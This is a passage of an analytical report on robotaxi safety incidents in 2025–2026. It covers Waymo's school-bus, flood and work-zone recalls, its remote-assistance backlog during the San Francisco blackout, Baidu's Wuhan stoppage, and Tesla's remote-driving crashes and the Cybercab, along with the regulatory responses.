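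Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but inconclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, somebody had to see the car and report it.

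### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software identified the flooded road as possibly impassable, but the car slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away.

The sensors and perception software therefore worked correctly, but the response was wrong. On faster roads, a Waymo might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. The filing gives no reason for this design. One plausible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, while most standing water is shallow enough to cross. But cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface of muddy water, not its depth, so slowing down doesn't help the car determine whether it can get through.

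The filing mentions no request for remote help here either. If the car had stopped before the water and sent a request, a worker might have recognised the flood on camera and sent the car back. Someone at Waymo could also have acted earlier, since two flash flood warnings were in force in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect*. A fleet operator can use such a warning to keep its cars out of a whole district, which isn't possible for a car that responds only to the road ahead.

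Waymo began doing so the same day. It changed its weather limits and maps to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy. The restrictions evidently weren't enough, because that month the company paused all service in San Antonio and Atlanta (Hawkins, 2026).

### Closed ramps and motorway work zones

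In Phoenix, Arizona, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a motorway ramp and into planned roadworks. They failed to recognise the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, then restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

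On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area entered motorway lanes where crews were working, driving between the cones that marked the closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. The second explanation resembles the school bus defect, in which the software also followed a sensible rule at the expense of a more important one.

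A passenger, Elliot Slade, was probably in one of these cars. In a post that SFist (2026) quotes, Slade described feeling "utterly helpless" as a Waymo drove through cones at motorway speed, swerved round lorries and pulled away from the police. The police could also see the error but had no better way to correct it than Slade did.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The updated software is supposed to recognise work zones better, rank them above other motorway hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles in work zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

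### Restricting and updating a whole fleet

A fleet operator can deal with an error that affects every car in two ways. It can install new software, which takes time to write and check, or it can restrict the conditions in which the cars drive, for example by ruling out certain roads or weather. A restriction leaves the error in the software but keeps the cars away from the places where it does harm. Waymo can impose one within hours because it owns the cars and controls their maps.

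| Fault | Known events | Restriction | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | From 22 September 2025 | None at school times; Waymo refused the Austin district's request | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering closed ramps in Phoenix | 11 and 19 April 2026 | After reviews that began on 20 April | Part of the June update |
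| Entering Bay Area work zones | 18 May 2026 | 19 May, on motorway driving | 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Waymo's committee did not begin its review until nine days after the first Phoenix event, when five more cars had already made the same mistake. Restricting motorway driving in Phoenix after the first event would probably have prevented the other five.

One error can recur like this because every car runs nearly the same software on the same maps. Suppose 100 cars come to a closed ramp every night. If each has a human driver with a 1% chance of missing the sign, about one car enters on a typical night, and more than five almost never do. If all 100 instead run software that misreads 1% of closures, no car enters on 99 nights out of 100, and all 100 enter on the remaining night. The average is the same, but the software's errors all happen on one night. Real cars approach a ramp from different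 positions and in different traffic, so they won't all fail at once, but seven failed on a single day in the Bay Area.

Shared software also makes errors easier to correct. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days in November 2025 and 13 days in June 2026, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. But an update can spread a new error just as fast, as the August 2025 release did. Waymo installed the school bus fix in stages, which gives engineers a chance to notice a problem before it reaches every car.

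Waymo's cars were soon entering closed lanes again after the June update. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, attributes a new recall that November to 11 entries into closed motorway lanes. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV cited three cars that had entered work zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using motorways throughout the United States. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual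 Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but was in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated the officer's instruction as over once the officer was out of sight, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

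Waymo restricted its cars for floods and roadworks, but at school buses it relied on software alone. The Austin school district had asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying its cars were already better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

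Neither figure is easy to check. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country (Education Week, 2026). Most of the known violations come from Austin, where school buses have cameras, so dividing them by a national total would understate the error rate. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers recorded by the same cameras would be fairer, if someone also counted how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

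The district asked Waymo to withdraw its cars for a few hours a day in limited areas. Waymo does have an argument against this, because some of its customers would then travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Koopman suggests the milder options of putting safety drivers in the cars or using school-bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. With the first update in doubt and children crossing in front of the cars, the case for at least one of these measures was strong.

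Koopman also asks whether the company alone should make that decision. In California, officials can now close an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident, and the cars must leave and stay out until the incident ends, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rule probably wouldn't cover a daily school run, because it applies to incidents. In Austin, the school district could only ask the company to keep its cars away.

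## The San Francisco blackout: many cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reports. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis recognised most of the dark lights and, as designed, requested help when they were unsure. But they sent more requests than the remote staff could answer, and the waiting cars blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

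### From the fire to the suspended service

The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi rides. Waymo (2026) gave the company's account. The city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
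|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights went dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation, where a Waymo was blocking traffic, and had to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power; 911 dispatchers started calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rose well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out and met a stalled Waymo on the way |
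| 5:28 pm | City staff called the hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers called about another Waymo, which was blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, one of them was still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service; city staff called again to ask when a field team would reach the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about stalled cars peaked |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

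According to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the blackout. The city's records show a car in the way at 2:20 pm and calls to the hotline from about 3 pm. These early cases may have had causes other than the dark signals, but they were a warning. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems.

Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already on the streets. Cars returning to their depots also had to cross junctions without working traffic lights, so recalling them may have produced more requests for help. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The company complied, but Lurie later said it needed to be "more proactive", according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

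### How many cars stalled

Waymo counted 829 cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Those cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

Officially, these are stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total also includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic, because only a manual review could show whether each car needed help. The figure therefore probably overstates how many stops were due to unanswered requests. It also doesn't show how long the stops lasted, since a three-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once.

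In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest manually. According to SFCTA, there were at least 63 of these cars, though some were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes its records miss many cases because staff were too busy to write them down.

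### Why one car's caution became a citywide problem

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker for confirmation and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early on, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

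Waiting for help is sensible for a single car, because driving into crossing traffic could kill someone and an answer usually takes seconds. But a remote worker is a good backup only if most other cars don't need help at the same moment. The blackout caused a *common-cause failure*, in which one event makes many parts of a system fail together, including parts meant to back each other up. It led to hundreds of requests for help, which occupied all the available workers. It also weakened the next backup, the emergency hotline. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in requests.

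Koopman called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful because no single car had to make a mistake for the system to fail. But software and management are hard to separate here, because Waymo's software controlled when a car waited for a human.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A car in the middle of a jam can't move even after staff answer its request, so they have to free the car at the front first. That is difficult if the system treats each request as unrelated to the others. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should be classed as Level 4 rather than Level 3.

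Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars cross junctions there with fewer requests. Marking areas is probably the better change, because it reduces the number of requests, whereas the alert only reveals an increase sooner. But it removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are confused. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, though Waymo has not published how many a worker confirmed. Neither change would help much after an earthquake, when the cars might face rubble and broken roads as well as dark signals.

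### A queue with assumed numbers

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars send requests, so the rates in this example are assumptions. The 3,000 cars and 70 workers on duty are Waymo's figures for its whole service in February 2026.

Suppose that on an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The 3,000 requests an hour then take 90,000 seconds of work, which keeps an average of 25 workers busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy workers will exceed 40 only about 0.2% of the time. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would think 70 workers were plenty.

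In a blackout, let 1,000 of the cars send ten requests an hour while the other 2,000 carry on as before:

- The cars send 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000 requests an hour.
- At 30 seconds each, these would keep 100 workers busy.
- The 70 workers on duty can answer 8,400 an hour.
- The backlog therefore grows by 3,600 requests an hour.

The queue can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting at one dark signal can't reach the next. With these numbers, it would level off at about 450 cars stopped in traffic at any moment, each waiting a little over three minutes. They would hold up other cars, which might then send requests of their own.

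Waymo could clear this queue by having 30 more workers ready. It could also cut the requests from ten to six an hour for each affected car, which would reduce the load to about 67 workers. Marking the area as blacked out could do this within minutes, much faster than calling in 30 trained people.

Waymo's own figures raise a doubt about its explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, and half of them had happened in the hour after 5 pm, 29 workers could have handled that hour's requests. So either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, far fewer than 70 workers were available, or most of the requests were about something else, such as the traffic jams. Waymo told Markey in its letter that each request can go only to a worker certified for that type, which gives some support to the second possibility. Smith suspects that companies across the industry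 have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the number of requests and the waiting times. It claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, then released that number three weeks later. At the March hearing, it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It also declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, although it had published the number of each two weeks earlier.

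A larger fleet could make the problem worse. With 20,000 cars, Waymo's target for the end of 2027, the same ordinary rate of requests would keep 167 workers busy on average, and about 205 would be enough almost all the time. That is 23% above the average, compared with 60% for 3,000 cars. A company that staffed for ordinary days would therefore have less spare capacity per car in a blackout as its fleet grew.

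### What the companies told Senator Markey

All seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars need help, the number missing from the queue example. Waymo argued that the raw count is not "material", because its cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker answers, and that competitors could learn from it. The first argument is a fair reason not to treat every request as a failure, but at dark signals on 20 December, the cars that needed confirmation stayed where they were until somebody answered. The most useful figure would be how often a car has to stop and wait for an answer, and for how long.

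The companies' main defence is that remote staff give advice and do not drive, apart from Tesla's low-speed remote driving. This is a good answer to the fear that a distant worker on a slow connection might crash a car, but a weaker one to the problem in San Francisco, because a car that won't move without advice still depends on the adviser. The advice can also be wrong, as it was in Austin.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that average one-way delays between car and worker ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300.

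| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

"Not given" means Markey's published findings contain no figure. No federal standard limits these delays, and the office argues that each company has in effect chosen its own limit. For a car at a dark junction, a third of a second matters far less than several minutes in a queue. Waymo says the average wait for advice, including the worker's time, is "a matter of seconds". Since most requests come on ordinary days, that average could stay low even if hundreds of cars waited far longer on one evening.

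The office also criticises Waymo for basing half its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Knowledge of American road rules is relevant to the job, but distance helps in a disaster because a blackout in San Francisco can't also cut the power to workers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and planned a bill to set standards for workers' locations, workers' qualifications, delays and reporting, according to a press release from his office. Reporting would probably help most, because regulators could use it to judge whether a company has enough staff for a surge in requests.

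The letters also suggest a gap in the cars' fallback. Waymo designs its cars to pull over somewhere safe if they lose a stable connection, but Aurora's lorries make a safe manoeuvre if nobody answers for any reason. In the blackout the connection apparently worked and the answers were only late, so Waymo's fallback may never have started. A time limit on waiting would have helped some of the stalled Waymos, though a car at the front of a queue at a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

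### The work left to police and fire crews

Emergency workers had little time for stalled cars that day. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Most of these calls had nothing to do with Waymo, but between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The hotline calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

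When a driverless car is in their way, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote worker can't move the car either, the company can release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step takes someone away from the emergency. Driverless cars also obstruct emergency crews outside of disasters. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance after a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin.

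The hotline would have been inexpensive to fix. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about one every ten minutes, and even including time on hold, they would have occupied one person for only half of that period. Other agencies may have called too, but a few workers reserved for the hotline could probably have answered most calls immediately.

The size of the blackout may have been new to Waymo, as the company says, but the city had struggled to get help through Waymo's hotline before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

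California now sets deadlines for such calls. Under a law known as AB 1777, whose text FindLaw reproduces, companies running cars with no human operator inside have had these duties since 1 July 2026:

- A remote worker who knows the status of all the company's cars must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds.
- Each car must have a two-way voice link through which emergency crews can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds.
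- The worker must be able to hold the car still, let the crew move it, or make it move as the crew directs.
- If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.
- When officials declare an emergency area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

The California DMV can't renew a company's permit, or allow its cars to drive in more conditions, unless the company certifies that it meets its duties towards emergency crews. The agency says rules adopted in April 2026 also let it limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

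These rules would have ended 53-minute calls, but they might not have cleared the road. The two-minute deadline is for sending the instruction. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car stuck in a jam can't leave however quickly the company sends the instruction. On 20 December the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area of a fire, but at 5:43 a Waymo was fully blocking a street on the way there.

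SFMTA therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Asked by the commission, Waymo said the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rule-making. That position is hard to defend when an ambulance was 40 minutes late. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

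### Mass stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures trapped some of them after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. 箫雨 reports in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应：拥堵干扰正常运营* that several ran out of charge while they waited, and Waymo's roadside teams had to tow them away. The new blackout alert did not help, and remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery. To prevent this, Waymo would have had to keep its cars out of the area or withdraw them before their charge ran low.

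A larger stoppage took place in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. Robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across the city, where it had more than 1,000 cars, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reports. Some cars stopped on fast ring roads, and other vehicles ran into them from behind, but police reported no injuries.

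凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped where they were as a safety response. Baidu had not published a cause by September, so this explanation is not certain. If it is right, extra remote workers would not have helped, because the cars could not reach the ones already on duty. As in San Francisco, a response that may be cautious for one car became dangerous when one event triggered it in many.

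One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, unable to get effective help through the emergency button or the screen, until police came. Another pressed the button and within about 15 seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Neither passenger could override the car except by leaving it, which on an elevated road could be more dangerous than staying inside.

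China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars in April, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), and later resumed in some cities after a safety review. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. AB 1777 specifies how quickly a person must answer the emergency services, but not what a car must do when nobody answers its request for help.

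## Tesla's robotaxis: remote driving and cars without a steering wheel

During the San Francisco blackout, people had to collect the Waymo cars that remote advice could not free. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a stuck taxi themselves. Since September 2026, some Tesla taxis have had no built-in steering wheel or pedals, so passengers and firefighters can't drive them if they get stuck.

### From the front seat to a remote desk

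Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes them as ordinary Model Ys with an employee in the front seat as a safety monitor. The monitors could hit a "kill switch", according to a report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). Tesla's crash reports show that they also called remote staff when a car would not move.

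A stop switch is useful only if the monitor sees the error coming. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces Tesla's accounts of its crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor on board. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was usually stationary. In five, the Tesla hit a stationary object while the software was driving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Four of those five happened at 6 mph or less, so the monitors probably misjudged the gap or trusted the car to stop. We can't tell from the reports how many other collisions the monitors prevented.

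Tesla tested cars without safety monitors in December 2025 and then offered customers rides without them, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The cars in two crashes that March still had monitors, so the removal was gradual.

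The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and had 24 reported crashes, or about one per 80,000 miles. For the period with monitors, Fortune (2026) estimates one crash per 57,000 miles. This doesn't show that the cars are safer without monitors, because the software, the cities and the traffic also changed. The driverless crashes were unevenly spread, with nine in August. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports only two between mid-June and mid-July, both caused by human drivers who hit a stationary Tesla.

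Fortune compares its estimate with Tesla's own figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The comparison is probably too harsh on the robotaxis, because Tesla had to report even a pedicab clipping a mirror, which an ordinary driver might never report. But the count may also be incomplete. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crash.

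### Crashes under remote control

Tesla allows remote staff to drive a car at under 10 mph to reposition it or get it out of a difficult spot, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions*. By September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes that happened while remote staff were driving. Detailed public accounts exist for three of them, in Electrek's article on the first 17 crashes and its *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

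| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver did | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It had stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward | Turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | One minor injury |
| January 2026, Austin | It had stopped, and the monitor asked for help with navigation | Drove straight into a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped wing and tyre |
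| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | Drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Minor damage |

Nobody was riding as a customer in the July crash, so the injured person was presumably the monitor.

Motorhead found that the car had stopped or could not continue in four of the five cases. The report on the fifth gives no reason for the remote driving. In two of the five cases, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the driver-type field, so anyone sorting the federal data by that field would miss those two.

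Companies don't file crash reports on remote interventions that go well, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in a crash report ended in a collision would hold however good the remote drivers were. Judging their safety requires the total number of interventions, because five crashes would be alarming in 500 interventions but might not be in 50,000. Tesla has not disclosed that total, even to Senator Markey's office.

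Even so, five crashes seems like a lot, because remote staff drive only at low speed and only to move stuck cars. If remote driving made up 0.1% of the fleet's first 3 million miles, which is a guess, that would be 3,000 miles, or one crash every 600 miles. But remote drivers get the hardest places, such as a dead end with no room to turn, so a fair comparison would be with a person driving the same car out of the same spot.

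Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Its specially trained staff do have a tool that can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Motorhead found no case of a person driving remotely in the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021.

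### Why driving from a distance is harder than giving advice

Suppose a driver takes 0.85 seconds to react to an obstacle. At 9 mph, the car travels 3.4 metres in that time and another 1.2 metres under hard braking, so a driver in the seat would need about 4.6 metres to stop. If a remote driver's link takes 200 milliseconds each way, the delays to the picture and then the command add 1.6 metres, which is enough to turn a near miss with a barricade into a crash.

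Delay also makes steering harder. A driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel right, but the picture doesn't change for another 0.4 seconds. The driver is tempted to turn further in the meantime, and the car then swings too far. People can learn to make small corrections and wait, but this works only if the delay is fairly constant.

At the 2 mph of the Houston crash, the same delays would add only about 36 centimetres, so a limited view better explains that crash. Cameras can miss a low object close to the bumper, and slopes are hard to judge from a flat picture. A remote driver also can't feel a wheel sink into grass or press against something solid. But Tesla described the stump as hidden, so a driver in the car might have hit it too.

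A lost connection could be worse. If the link fails while someone is driving remotely, the car has to detect the failure and brake by itself, or it will keep following the last command, travelling 4.5 metres every second at 10 mph.

Remote assistance avoids these problems because the car still steers and brakes using current data from its own sensors. It can reject a path through a barricade, and its software can still drive if the link drops. But the car can't catch every human error, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin showed.

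Remote driving is still useful when a car is stuck because its software can't find a way out. Sending someone to the car takes much longer. Waymo's 2 mph limit seems safer for this job, since a car at 2 mph has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph. Tesla could also keep automatic braking on during remote driving. Tesla hasn't explained in its published accounts why the cars failed to stop for the fence and the barricade, both of which should be easy to detect.

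### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, which it describes in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before a launch, but NHTSA can check afterwards whether a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all the standards that apply to it. The audit, AQ26002, examines the process and technical data behind that certification, in particular how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply.

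Regulators wrote many of the standards with human drivers in mind. If a standard sets out how a brake pedal must work, a car with no pedal either fails the standard or falls outside it, depending on how one reads the text. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reading, Tesla may need to change the car or apply for an exemption, which federal law has traditionally limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

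Zoox had also certified its own taxi without a steering wheel, and regulators approved it only after a formal review, Fortune (2026) reports. The rules are changing slowly. NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards in 2022 to cover cars built without driving controls, but other standards still assumed a driver. In July 2026, The Star reported that the United States would explore allowing driverless cars without steering wheels. Tesla launched the Cybercab less than two months later.

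The audit concerns whether the car legally complies, while a separate petition concerns how it drives. On 23 September, someone asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, break the speed limit in active school zones, citing three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review, DP26010, on 9 October to decide whether to grant the request, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The file listed no crashes, and opening a review doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

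Three videos are too few to show how often this happens, but the alleged error is serious. A car going 25 mph in a 15 mph zone needs nearly three times the braking distance it would need at the limit. The error is also likely to be a silent failure, so remote staff wouldn't know to step in. A passenger might notice, but a Cybercab has no brake pedal.

By mid-November, the Cybercab had appeared in eight crash reports (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved cars that Tesla had fitted with a steering wheel and pedals for human supervisors. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the driverless crashes all happened at about 5 mph or less. The two articles disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that led to hospital treatment,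 while Webtekno says both injury crashes happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver.

Tesla evidently still wants a person at the controls when it takes the Cybercab somewhere new. In November, about two dozen Cybercabs were driving around Detroit with temporary steering wheels and test drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

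Firefighters can sometimes drive a Waymo out of their way, but they can't do this with a standard Cybercab because it has no steering wheel. California law requires a company to share a manual override only if the car has one. Crews would need a remote driver or a tow truck to move a Cybercab, so Tesla's remote driving becomes more important.

### What a passenger can still do

Passengers in a driverless taxi can usually call the company's support staff, open a door, or ask the car to pull over, all of which are weak forms of override.

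A rider's request to stop works best when an error is obvious and develops slowly, and is little use against a sudden one. In Dallas in September 2026, a Tesla robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A rider who spotted the hole from 20 metres away would have had about 1.5 seconds to find the button, and the car would then have needed time to slow down.

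Stopping can also be the wrong response. The Waymo passenger whose car drove through motorway roadworks in May 2026 had good reason to want to get out, but a stationary car in a closed lane is in the way of lorries and work crews. A passenger can't easily tell whether the car will stop somewhere safe.

Calling support depends on a working connection, a free agent and a passenger who is awake, and many passengers fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on the ride home from a party. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to check on him. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff have asked the police to check on passengers who didn't get out, and that officers have found some of them drunk and asleep.

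It is hard for remote staff to decide when to call emergency services about an unresponsive rider. Through a cabin camera, a drunk person asleep can look much like someone who has had a stroke. Ignoring the rider could be fatal, but each false alarm takes up an emergency crew. Waymo says it has more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. This is less of an improvement if its staff have become slower to call rather than better at waking people.

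The door is the only one of these controls that a passenger can use without software accepting the request or a person answering. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car came to rest on the teenager's foot. According to Waymo, the passenger had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out while the car was still moving. According to the police report, an officer overheard the passenger say that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* gives both accounts, which could be compatible if the car stopped because of the open door and then asked him to leave.

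The car stayed on his foot until emergency crews lifted it. Staying still is the right default for a car that may be touching someone, because moving could drag them, as Cruise's taxi did to a woman in San Francisco. In this case, though, staying still prolonged the injury. After checking which way was safe, someone at the wheel could perhaps have rolled the car clear in a second or two.

Locking the doors while the car is moving could protect an impatient teenager, but it could also trap someone in a sinking car, especially if the electrics fail. Maxwell also mentions a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. A better design would probably warn the passenger, slow the car as soon as someone pulls the handle, and always leave a mechanical way out.

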